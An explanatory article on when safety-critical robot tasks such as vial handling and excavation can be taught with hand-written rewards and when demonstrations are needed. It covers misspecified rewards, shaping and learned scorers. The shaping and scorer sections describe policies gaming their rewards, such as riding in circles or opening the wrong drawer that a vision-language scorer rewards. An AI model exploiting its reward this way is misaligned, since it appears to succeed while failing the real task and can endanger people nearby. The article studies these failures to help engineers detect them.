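# Teaching agents safety-critical tasks by demonstration when the reward is hard to write

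## Rewards, demonstrations and dangerous tasks: the basic ideas

Learning from demonstration is a way of training a machine by showing it a task. An expert does the task, a computer records what the expert observed and did, and a learning program uses the recordings to produce behaviour that the machine can carry out by itself. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) also call this "imitation learning" in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*.

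The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which an engineer writes a rule for scoring behaviour and the machine raises its score by trial and error, without demonstrations. This works well for games, where the aim is to win and the score is obvious, but badly for some other tasks, such as handling chemicals in a laboratory or digging on a building site. Skilled people can demonstrate these tasks, but writing down everything they are careful about is much harder, and a machine that learns by making mistakes may hurt someone.

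### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is the system that learns and acts, such as a robot arm and its control software. At each moment, the state describes the agent's situation. The agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) changes to a new state. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

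In *SAFE-CHEM*, for example, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained a robot chemist at the University of Liverpool. Its arm moves vials and beakers around a bench. At every step the policy receives 29 numbers: seven for the position and orientation of the gripper, two for how far the gripper is open, fourteen for the positions and speeds of the arm's seven joints, three for where the object is and three for where it should go. The policy returns an action with seven components.

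A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour makes the total over time as large as possible. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as an expected sum:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E means the average over anything left to chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, except at γ = 1, where all rewards count equally. V is the value of the starting state, which differs from the reward there because a step that earns nothing now may lead to higher rewards later. An agent that considered only its next reward would therefore often do badly.

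In RL, the agent repeatedly observes the state, acts, receives a reward, sees the new state, and adjusts its policy to favour actions that led to high total reward. This poses two difficulties. The agent has to explore, which means trying actions that look poor by its current estimates, because otherwise it would never find out that some of them are good. And when a reward arrives late, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. Deep RL uses neural networks in the same loop.

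### The vial example

In a hypothetical example, a robot must carry an open vial from one bench to another. It can go straight across a walkway that people use, which takes 4 steps, or around it, which takes 8. The engineer writes a reward function that gives 20 points for arriving and subtracts 1 for each step. The function should also subtract a penalty, w, for crossing the walkway, because somebody might be on it, but the engineer forgot to include it.

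With no discounting, the two routes score as follows:

- across the walkway: 20 − 4 = 16 (it should have been 16 − w)
- around it: 20 − 8 = 12

An agent that optimises perfectly therefore crosses the walkway, every time. Nothing has gone wrong with the learning.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard trial-and-error method, keeps an estimate of the value of each position. After every step it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next position. Suppose for simplicity that all the estimates start at zero and that each update moves the estimate the whole way. On the first crossing, the estimate for the last position before the goal becomes 20 − 1 = 19, and the estimates for the earlier positions become −1. On the second crossing, the estimate for the position one step further back becomes 19 − 1 = 18. The next one back becomes 17 on the third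 crossing, and the estimate for setting out across the walkway reaches 16 on the fourth. The estimate for the detour takes eight trips to settle at 12. The agent then compares 16 with 12 and chooses the walkway. By then it has carried an open vial through people's path four times, and its policy is to keep doing so. A more efficient algorithm would need fewer trips but would make the same choice.

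### What makes a task safety-critical, and its reward hard to write

A task is safety-critical when some possible errors would harm people or could not be undone. If a robot drops an empty vial, someone can sweep up the glass and let it try again, but if it spills a corrosive liquid on a colleague, another attempt won't undo the injury. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, distinguish catastrophic outcomes, such as injuring a person, from merely undesirable ones. They cite a chess-playing robot that broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger in 2022. They argue that in a rich enough setting, nobody can rigidly define or simulate every catastrophic outcome.

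It therefore makes sense to count safety violations separately from failures to finish the task. A safety violation is an outcome that the testers have defined in advance as dangerous, such as a spill or a collision. The robot in the vial example could complete every delivery and still commit an unacceptable number of safety violations.

An engineer can't simply write the missing terms into the reward, because a reward function can only score what the agent's state contains. In the laboratory, Jones and colleagues gave their arm three tasks: lifting a vial and holding it up, as a chemist would to check for a change of colour or a precipitate; moving a vial from one instrument to another, such as from a scale to a hotplate; and slotting a vial into a rack. The obvious reward is 1 when the vial arrives and 0 otherwise. Adams and colleagues point out that such a sparse reward makes training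 long, because the robot gets no feedback until it happens to succeed. This reward also leaves out most of what a chemist cares about, such as whether the liquid stayed in, whether the gripper knocked the next vial, and whether anyone can see the precipitate from where they are standing. The engineer can't add terms for everything that matters here, because none of the 29 numbers in the agent's state describes the liquid or a person's hand.

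More sensors would help with that, but not with choosing the weights, such as how many seconds of delay one spilled drop is worth. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in motorway driving, where a driver trades off factors including following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and a mild preference for the middle lane. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They add that a goal such as the driver's "personal happiness" may be easy to state in English but very hard to express as a function of states. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

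In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might give +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for any that does the reverse. This reward captures only one part of a good merge, because it leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind. Arora and Doshi concede, though, that a rough reward function is good enough in many domains.

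Excavation is a useful test of that concession. *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation* (2026) describes how a fixed-base excavator has to coordinate four joints through a long cycle of digging, loading and dumping, in soil that varies from one spot to the next. A good operator also leaves the ground even, avoids buried pipes and never swings a full bucket over somebody's head, and judges much of this by eye. Although a reward for all this seems very hard to write, *ExT* (2025), which presents an excavator policy, trained a digging agent by RL in a simulator with many soils and starting positions, and the agent succeeded about 98% of the time. *ExT* used a human operator to show the agent how to recover from hitting obstacles scattered in the simulated ground. The agent dug until it hit one, and the operator then took over by remote control. Taking over from a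 learning agent to correct it is called an intervention. Its use here doesn't necessarily mean that the dangerous part of the job, unlike the routine part, lacked a writable reward, since a human operator may simply have been the quickest source of recoveries.

The choice between a reward and a demonstration can differ from one part of a job to the next. Gammelli and colleagues favour RL where the agent can practise easily, especially where a good simulator exists. They favour demonstrations where showing the task is easier or safer than programming it, scoring it, or letting the robot experiment, but warn against imitation where the expert is inconsistent or not very good.

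### What an agent can learn from a demonstration

A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task, as a sequence of observations and usually actions. The agent can learn from it the expert's actions, the reward behind those actions, or the constraints the expert respects.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. If the expert in the vial example always walks around, the policy does too, and nobody has to choose a value for w.

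Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. The expert takes four extra steps on every trip, and those steps are evidence about w. IRL is attractive because a reward can still apply when the room changes after the demonstrations. If someone rearranges the benches, the recorded movements may be useless, but the expert's reasons for them still hold.

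A constraint is a condition that the agent must not break, however much reward it would gain by doing so, such as never taking an open vial onto the walkway. Engineers often write constraints by hand. In *IL-ACT*, Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues (2026) pretrained a policy for a simulated 30-ton excavator on operators' demonstrations, then placed a limit, based on stopping distance, between the policy's commands and the machine's joints. When nobody has written a constraint down, a program can try to infer it from what experts never do.

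### From ALVINN to large demonstration sets

Accounts of imitation learning often begin with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct steering direction, rather than from a human driver. Pomerleau used artificial pictures because a varied enough set of real ones would have been hard to collect. The trained network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods. Pomerleau planned to have the network learn from a human driver, but foresaw that a person who drives well would never show it how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake.

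The plan worked about two years later. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, by Pomerleau, describes a network that trains on about five minutes of a person's driving and then takes over, at up to 20 miles per hour. The top speed came more from fast image processing than from the human driver. Learning from a person let the same method cover dirt tracks, two-lane highways and off-road driving, for which artificial pictures would have been prohibitively hard to generate. To make up for the mistakes missing from the person's driving, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van seemed to be out of position, and corrected the steering direction to match. The general problem is called distribution shift, which is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets.

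In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour in varying circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. According to Adams and colleagues, Russell did not offer an algorithm. Ng and Russell supplied three in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified a difficulty that IRL still faces, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour.

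In 2004, Abbeel and Ng used the name apprenticeship learning for learning a task from an expert. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the form of the reward, their algorithm finds a policy that scores nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own unknown reward function, even if it never recovers that function. According to Arora and Doshi, the best-known later success was a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to extract an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning with the resulting reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

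Current robot policies mostly copy actions, and on a far larger scale. Gammelli and colleagues single out vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce movements. But a large demonstration set does not necessarily contain much human skill. In *ExT*, the RL agent generated the 150,000 digging episodes in the simulator, equivalent to about 15 days of continuous digging. Jones and colleagues trained their policy on 4,000 demonstrations of each laboratory task, which software had generated from ten that a person recorded. They also added a fallback controller, a simpler and more predictable program that takes over when the policy seems uncertain and finishes the task by fixed rules.

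## Testing whether the task can be written as a reward

Recording demonstrations takes experts' time, so an engineer should first find out whether a written reward would do. The engineer can start by listing what a good worker does and avoids, preferably with the worker in the room, because people tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. The next step is to write a reward that covers the list, and the last is to look for behaviour that would score well under that reward but that the worker would call bad.

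For the vial, the list might be delivery, speed, no spills and distance from people. The engineer's reward covers only delivery and speed. Bad behaviour is easy to find, since crossing the walkway scores 16 and the detour scores 12.

That reward fails because a term is missing. Adding the term may not be enough, because its weight can be wrong. With w at 3, for example, the walkway would score 13 and the robot would still cross. For some tasks, no choice of terms and weights will work, because no reward on single states and actions can express them. An engineer can add a missing term if the agent's sensors measure what the term depends on, and can correct a weight after asking what risks people would accept. A task that no such reward can express needs a fuller description of the state, or something other than a reward.

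### A reward for picking up a rock

Lifting a single large rock with an ordinary excavator bucket is skilled work. The operator has to work the bucket under the rock through loose soil, without knowing the rock's weight, and a bucket that meets it too fast or at the wrong point can throw it. Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo (2025), in *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator*, trained a policy to do this on a simulated 66-tonne machine. Their reward subtracts five penalties at every time step, of which there are 60 a second:

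| What the term measures | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| Rock's horizontal distance from the goal, x metres | x² / 13 |
| Rock's vertical distance from the goal, z metres | z² / 8 |
| Energy use (joint force times joint speed, squared and summed) | sum / 120,000 |
| Change in the three joint commands since the last step (squared and summed) | sum / 12 |
| Pitch θ and roll φ of the cab, in radians | θ² + φ² |

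The reward also includes a bonus of 5 for each step when the rock is within 0.2 m of the goal in both directions and both cab angles are below 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees).

A tilt of 0.1 radian, the stated limit for the 66-tonne machine, incurs a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 per step. A rock lying 0.36 m off target horizontally incurs about the same penalty, since 0.36² / 13 ≈ 0.01. The penalties alone therefore weight the two equally, which an operator would be unlikely to do.

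The bonus changes it a great deal, but only once the rock is at the goal. Tilting past the limit then loses 5 points a step, 500 times the penalty, so the limit works almost like a constraint. While the bucket is still digging, there is no bonus to lose. Suppose that leaning to 0.2 radian, twice the limit, for a full second would get the rock to the goal one step sooner. The penalty for the lean is 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 points and the extra step at the goal adds 5, so leaning increases the total reward. Digging is also when the machine is likely to tip, because the bucket can get stuck in the ground. The tilt stayed within the limit throughout the successful episodes that Molaei and colleagues plot, so this weakness in the reward did not show up there.

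The reward also has no term for a thrown rock, although Molaei and colleagues warn that stopping the joints abruptly could fling the rock out of the bucket, even towards the cab. The closest term is the penalty for changing commands. Going from full speed to a dead stop on all three joints incurs a one-time penalty of at most 3/12 = 0.25, which is a twentieth of the bonus for a single step. The reward has no term for a bystander either, and couldn't have one, because the 17 numbers that the policy observes describe only the machine, the rock and the goal.

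The reward may also have a loophole. The episode ends early if the rock leaves the bucket's working area, and the reward does not penalise this. With the rock 4.5 m from the goal, the agent loses about 1.56 points a step, or nearly 780 over a full episode of 500 steps. An agent with no prospect of capturing the rock would therefore, in theory, score higher by knocking it out of the working area. Some training software adds an estimate of the remaining reward when an episode stops early, which would weaken this incentive. Molaei and colleagues do not describe agents knocking the rock away, but they do list the missing penalty for failure as a shortcoming.

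After 15 million simulated time steps, the policy succeeded in nine of ten trials under training conditions, eight of ten with new rock shapes and seven of ten in sand. Two people who operated the same simulator by keyboard succeeded in eight of ten and four of ten. The hand-written reward thus worked on a task that had looked too messy for one. But success meant meeting the bonus condition, so these counts do not measure how often a rock flew. Nobody had yet tried the policy on a real machine.

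### Rewards for autonomous driving

Comparing the scores a reward gives a few simple cases requires no training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for published research on teaching cars to drive by RL. The review covered 19 papers, ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its learning problem, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine from their authors.

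Their simplest check compares the scores of a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten rewards could be scored this way, and seven of those nine gave the higher score to the car that crashed. This can happen when the points for progress outweigh the penalty for the collision.

A subtler check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. For any reward that ranks arriving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing, there is some probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked score equally:

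score(parked) = p × score(arrive) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per crash and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road safety standards hardly apply.

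The same calculation works for the vial. Let a vial left on its bench score 0. A successful crossing scores 16, and a crossing that ends in a spill after two steps scores −2, because the reward has no term for spills. If p is the probability of a successful crossing, setting 0 = 16p − 2(1 − p) gives p = 1/9. Under this reward, the robot should therefore set out unless at least eight crossings in nine end in a spill. Even with 100 subtracted for a spill, it should set out when up to about one crossing in seven ends in a spill. If the laboratory would accept one spill in 10,000 crossings, a spill has to score about −160,000, against 20 for a delivery, and few engineers would choose that number without doing the calculation.

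One practical objection to penalties this large is that an agent that still drives badly may learn that it is safest never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this could happen, and suggest either starting from a policy that is already fairly good, which demonstrations can provide, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward should reflect the risk that people would actually accept.

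All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error, changing the weights until the car drove acceptably. This tends to fit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. A reward that produced good driving after a short run may produce different behavior after a long one, when the agent has had time to find what scores best. Watching the agent is still useful when it changes the engineer's mind about what the task requires, but adjusting the weights only because the agent then behaves better is riskier. The review covered research papers from 2021 and earlier, not cars on sale, and Knox and colleagues only suspected that other fields had the same habits.

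### Tasks that no reward can express

Engineers usually write a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward. In one example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies score higher than all the others.

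Another of their examples has the same structure as the following rule. A robot repeatedly leaves a room and comes back. The room has a left and a right door, and the robot may leave by either but must return by the other. Let L and R be the rewards for leaving by the left and right doors, and l and r the rewards for returning by them. The permitted schemes earn L + r and R + l, and the forbidden ones earn L + l and R + r. Each pair adds up to L + R + l + r, so no choice of rewards can make both permitted schemes earn more than both forbidden ones.

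An engineer can fix this case by recording in the state which door the robot last used, so that the reward for coming back can depend on it. Many laboratory rules also depend on what happened earlier, such as checking a label before pouring. Pouring first and checking afterwards involves the same actions, and earns the same undiscounted total unless the state records whether the check has happened. But an engineer can't put the whole past into the state, because the number of possible histories grows too fast for the agent to learn from them.

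It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that in another of the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues, the good and bad policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. The two policies behave identically, so it matters little that no reward separates them. This objection doesn't apply to the door rule. Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the tasks could not be expressed by any reward. The share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks are a poor guide to real jobs, though, so the result mainly shows that the counterexamples are not isolated cases.

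For small problems, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and then searches for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies highest. It needs a finite list of states and a complete model of the environment, and nobody has such a model for an excavator digging in soil. Even if a suitable reward exists for each of several rooms, there may be no single reward that suits them all. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers wider classes of task, including those with several objectives and those where the attitude to risk matters, as when a laboratory cares more about its worst day than its average one.

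An engineer can still check this informally by asking whether the worker could approve of one recording but not another that contains the same states and actions. If so, the state should include more information.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward, such as 1 for a delivered vial, is easy to write and leaves the agent free to find its own method, but it makes training slow. Shaping adds smaller rewards and penalties along the way, such as the distance penalties for the rock. Knox and colleagues found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. These hints about how to drive well can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving oddly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that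 every shaping term an engineer adds also gives the policy something new to exploit.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a well-known case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in circles instead. The vial robot could do much the same if the engineer added 3 points for every step that brings the vial nearer to the far bench. Stepping forward and then back would earn it 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point each time, and with no time limit it could repeat this forever without delivering the vial.

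Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The engineer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number for how promising it is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, let Φ be minus the number of steps remaining by the shortest route, with γ = 1. A step forward now earns 1 and a step back loses 1, so shuttling gains nothing. Over a whole journey the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start) = 0 − (−4) = 4 for either route. The walkway now scores 20 and the detour 16. The gap is still 4 points, so the robot still crosses the walkway. Potential-based shaping preserves the engineer's mistakes along with everything else. The cancellation also relies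 on Φ taking the same value wherever an episode can end.

The distance penalties in the rock reward don't have this form, because they depend on where the rock is at each step rather than how far it has just moved. This could make it worthwhile to end a hopeless episode by knocking the rock away. That doesn't make the penalties a bad choice, since the policy learned the task, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

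Keeping the best policy unchanged does not guarantee that the agent finds it sooner. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two styles of shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. Its advantage was that training still worked when the shaping terms were badly scaled, which helps an engineer who has to guess the weights.

### Rewards written by language models

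Language models can now write the reward, and on standard tests they do it better than people. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model write several reward functions as code. It trains a policy on each in a simulator, then gives the model statistics on how each policy did, and the model revises the best reward. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a visual check. Its language model, GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks, uses videos of the trained policies to describe what went wrong in each subtask, then rewrites the code.

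On 12 tabletop tasks, the rewards from both systems led to much higher success rates than the benchmark's hand-written rewards, and policies from the newer system succeeded about 90% of the time. Both systems also beat the hand-written rewards on four harder tasks for a simulated humanoid. One of these tasks was to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The hand-written reward and Eureka's led the humanoid to kick or throw the package. The visual check detected the throwing, and the revised reward produced a push.

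These results undermine the idea that writing a good reward takes a human specialist, but they are less reassuring about safety. The system could correct the throwing because the instruction asked for a push. It would not have checked a requirement that the instruction left out. Lee and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4.1, to judge how well each policy followed its instruction, based on five videos per policy. The method also needs a simulator, because it takes too much practice to run in a working laboratory. A humanoid task took five rounds with eight candidate rewards each and 10 million steps per candidate, or up to 400 million steps in all. The simulator has to include whatever matters to the task, since one that doesn't include liquid can't penalise a spill.

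### Models that score a robot's progress

A vision-language model can also supply the reward directly. It takes the instruction and a video of the robot, and returns a score. This might avoid the limits of the robot chemist's 29 numbers, because a video can show a spill that they leave out.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such scores are. They had 22 models score progress in 2,831 recordings of real robots, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and compared the results with scores that a person had checked. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average, and the worst by 1.61. RoboReward 8B, a much smaller model they had trained for this task, was off by 0.67. Developers have since released stronger general-purpose models, so the best current error is probably lower.

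RoboReward 8B was trained largely on demonstrations, which show almost nothing but success. To add examples of failure, Lee and colleagues cut videos short and paired videos with instructions that the robot had not followed. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

They then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks and ran 20 trials for each result:

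| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A specialised scorer can evidently teach a robot a good deal, though not yet as much as a person pressing a button for success.

A reward model with low average error can still score the same behavior differently when the instruction is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept each video fixed and reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. One model gave a robot 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for an equivalent wording. With the most thorough rewordings, GPT-5.1 gave both failing and passing scores to the same video in 30% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in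 16%, and RoboReward 8B in 11%. These rates are inflated because each video had about nine rewordings and one disagreement was enough to count. A single rewording reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict about 10% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. A robot that always receives the same wording wouldn't face this problem directly, but the engineer couldn't tell whether that wording was a good one.

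A more serious worry is that a policy will learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that this happens, and that the usual checks miss it. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. Cases in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. RoboReward 8B had a similar effect. When Luo and colleagues tried the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row below, the pattern held:

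| Reward used in training | Right drawer opened | Wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The completion record is a very simple hand-written reward, and it did at least as well as the learned scorer without the side effect. Where a simulator can measure what matters, it may be unnecessary to have a model judge it from pictures.

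When Robometer scored a success and a wrong-drawer failure, it gave the success the higher score only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An engineer who checked it beforehand on random pairs of one success and one failure would have found it accurate, because it scored the success higher in 85% of them. But most of those failures were attempts that got nowhere. The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, which puts the attempts that got nowhere at about 0.18.

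Those averages are enough to predict the result of training. RL on an existing policy often includes a penalty for straying from it. In the ideal case, such training multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the penalty is strong, so that the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Here 0.64 and 0.61 are both well above 0.32, so right and wrong drawers both become more common, at the expense of the feeble attempts. This happens even though the scorer rates the wrong drawer slightly below the right one.

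Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that an engineer can run before training. The engineer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the dangerous or mistaken outcomes by hand, scores every run, and compares the averages. The test's prediction was correct in all nine cases they tried, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the test predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and training raised that error from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it didn't predict this error, and the error disappeared. The evidence comes from only two tasks, but the mathematics doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so the test should also work for hand-written rewards.

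Some fixes for scoring errors work better than others. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model answered yes too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting a yes only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 sharply reduced false successes in a check of 40 recordings. A threshold helps less when the robot opens the wrong drawer. In one set of drawer trials, Robometer's own success test, with a threshold of 0.6, accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) made scores more accurate by using demonstrations to improve the scorer's instruction, but it also warns that small errors can change what the policy learns. Luo and colleagues had more success by changing the pictures. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place in the simulator, then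 had Robometer score the altered scene. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing extra, and the side effect vanished, as the last row of the table shows. This fix wouldn't work for a spill, because putting the liquid back in the vial would hide the harm.

### When a hand-written reward is good enough

A reward that fails one of these checks may still serve for most of the job, with a constraint, or conditions inferred from what experts avoid, covering the rest. An engineer can reasonably rely on the reward alone if:

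1. The agent's state includes a measurement of everything on the worker's list, including the harms.
2. The worker would never approve of one recording and reject another that contains the same states and actions.
3. The reward agrees with the worker on easy comparisons, such as an idle machine against a crashed one, or a rock set down against a rock thrown.
4. The failure rate at which acting and doing nothing score equally is one that the people at risk would accept.
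5. Any shaping is potential-based, or fades out before training ends.
6. Among the starting policy's attempts, the dangerous ones score below the average of those they could replace.
7. After a long training run in simulation, a worker who watches the highest-scoring episodes finds nothing to object to.

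## Counting the cost of learning by trial and error

A reward can pass all of these checks and still be dangerous to learn from. In RL, an agent usually finds out that an action is bad by taking it and being penalized, so the harm has to happen before the penalty can change what the agent does.

Suppose the engineer in the vial example scores a spill at −160,000, which matches a tolerance of one spill in 10,000 crossings. Suppose also that one crossing in 1,000 ends in a spill, and that the detour never does. A crossing is then worth about 16 − 160 = −144 points on average, against 12 for the detour, so the reward favours the detour. But the agent isn't given the spill rate. Until the first spill, every crossing scores 16, so the agent keeps crossing. It switches to the detour only after the first spill, which comes on average on the 1,000th crossing.

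The agent might also get lucky and make 1,000 crossings in a row without a spill. The chance of this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An engineer who stopped training at that point would have a correct reward and no recorded spills, but the policy would still cross the walkway on every trip.

### How many attempts a real task takes

Molaei and colleagues trained their rock-lifting policy for 15 million steps. At 60 steps a second, a real excavator would need about 69 hours of continuous digging to complete them. Each attempt lasts at most 500 steps, so the agent made at least 30,000 attempts, and about one in five still failed at the end of training. At that rate, 30,000 attempts would produce 6,000 failures, and the actual total was probably higher because the policy started untrained.

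Many of those failures would have been harmless, such as a rock that never made it into the bucket. Others could have thrown the rock or tipped the machine. Somebody would also have to put the rock back after every attempt, which would add 1,000 hours if each reset took two minutes. The total score stopped improving after about 8 million steps, so an engineer who knew when to stop could have avoided nearly half of the attempts. The remaining 16,000 would still be far too many for a 66-tonne machine with people nearby. In the simulator, the whole run took about 17 hours on one workstation.

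A policy that has to work outdoors may need much more practice. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi et al., 2025) describes a policy from ETH Zurich that picks up boulders with the ordinary digging bucket of a 12-ton excavator. The policy trained on about eight years of simulated experience, or at least 8.7 million attempts of at most 29 seconds each. The human operator in the field tests had about 300 hours of experience on excavators and did somewhat better than the policy. The 300 hours understate the operator's relevant experience a little, since people already know a good deal about rocks before they first use an excavator.

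### Training in simulation

Practising in a simulator removes the danger, as long as what the agent learns there still works on the real machine. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so engineers vary the simulated conditions between attempts, a technique called domain randomisation. A policy that has worked in a wide range of simulated soils is more likely to work in the soil on site, even if none of the simulated soils matched it exactly.

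Grütter and colleagues simulated the excavator and the rocks in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, and calculated the soil's resistance separately with a standard earth-moving formula. They scanned 50 real rocks and varied their mass and friction, along with the soil's cohesion and hardness. Because hydraulic machines respond late, they also gave each attempt a random delay of up to 1.2 seconds between command and response. They included the policy's recent turning commands in its input so that it could learn to compensate for the delay.

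Their reward gives small amounts for lining up with the boulder, getting the bucket under it, holding it and lifting it, and 20 points for finishing. It subtracts small amounts for jerky commands, a fast-moving bucket and turning while digging. A failed attempt loses only half a point. Counting only the 20 points for finishing and the half point for failing, an attempt is worth starting if it has a better than 2.4% chance of success (0.5/20.5 ≈ 0.024). That threshold does no harm in simulation, but a site manager would require a much higher one.

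The field tests used 10 trials for each combination of rock and soil:

| Rock and soil | Policy in simulation | Policy in the field | Human operator in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rock, soft soil | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large rock, soft soil | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Small rock, hard soil | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Large rock, hard soil | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| Overall | 94% | 70% | 83% |

The RL policy learned without demonstrations to drag the bucket along hard ground and dig straight into soft ground, which is a real achievement. Overall, it differed from the operator by five successes in 40, which could be due to chance. A person still had to click on the target rock in the camera image before each attempt.

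The drop from simulation to the field is harder to attribute to chance. Most of it came in hard soil, where average success fell from 91% to 55%. The large rocks in the field were smaller than those in the simulator, which should have made them easier, if anything. Grütter and colleagues attribute most of the failures to perception. The tracking lost small rocks when the bucket hid them, whereas the operator remembered where they were. Some rocks were partly buried, so the sensor measured only the top. In soft ground, soil gradually filled the bucket and left no room for the rock, an effect the simulator did not model. Grütter and colleagues say simulating individual particles could fix some of this, but would currently be too slow for RL on this scale.

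The simulator used by Molaei and colleagues models soil that moves and piles up, and they cite earlier work in which it reproduced digging forces and soil movement to within 10–25%. But the simulated joints reach the commanded speed instantly. Hydraulic joints respond late, which matters most when the bucket has to slow down gently to keep the rock in. The policy also receives the exact position of the rock's centre of mass, which it would have to estimate from a camera on a building site. Molaei and colleagues expect the policy to need further training on real data.

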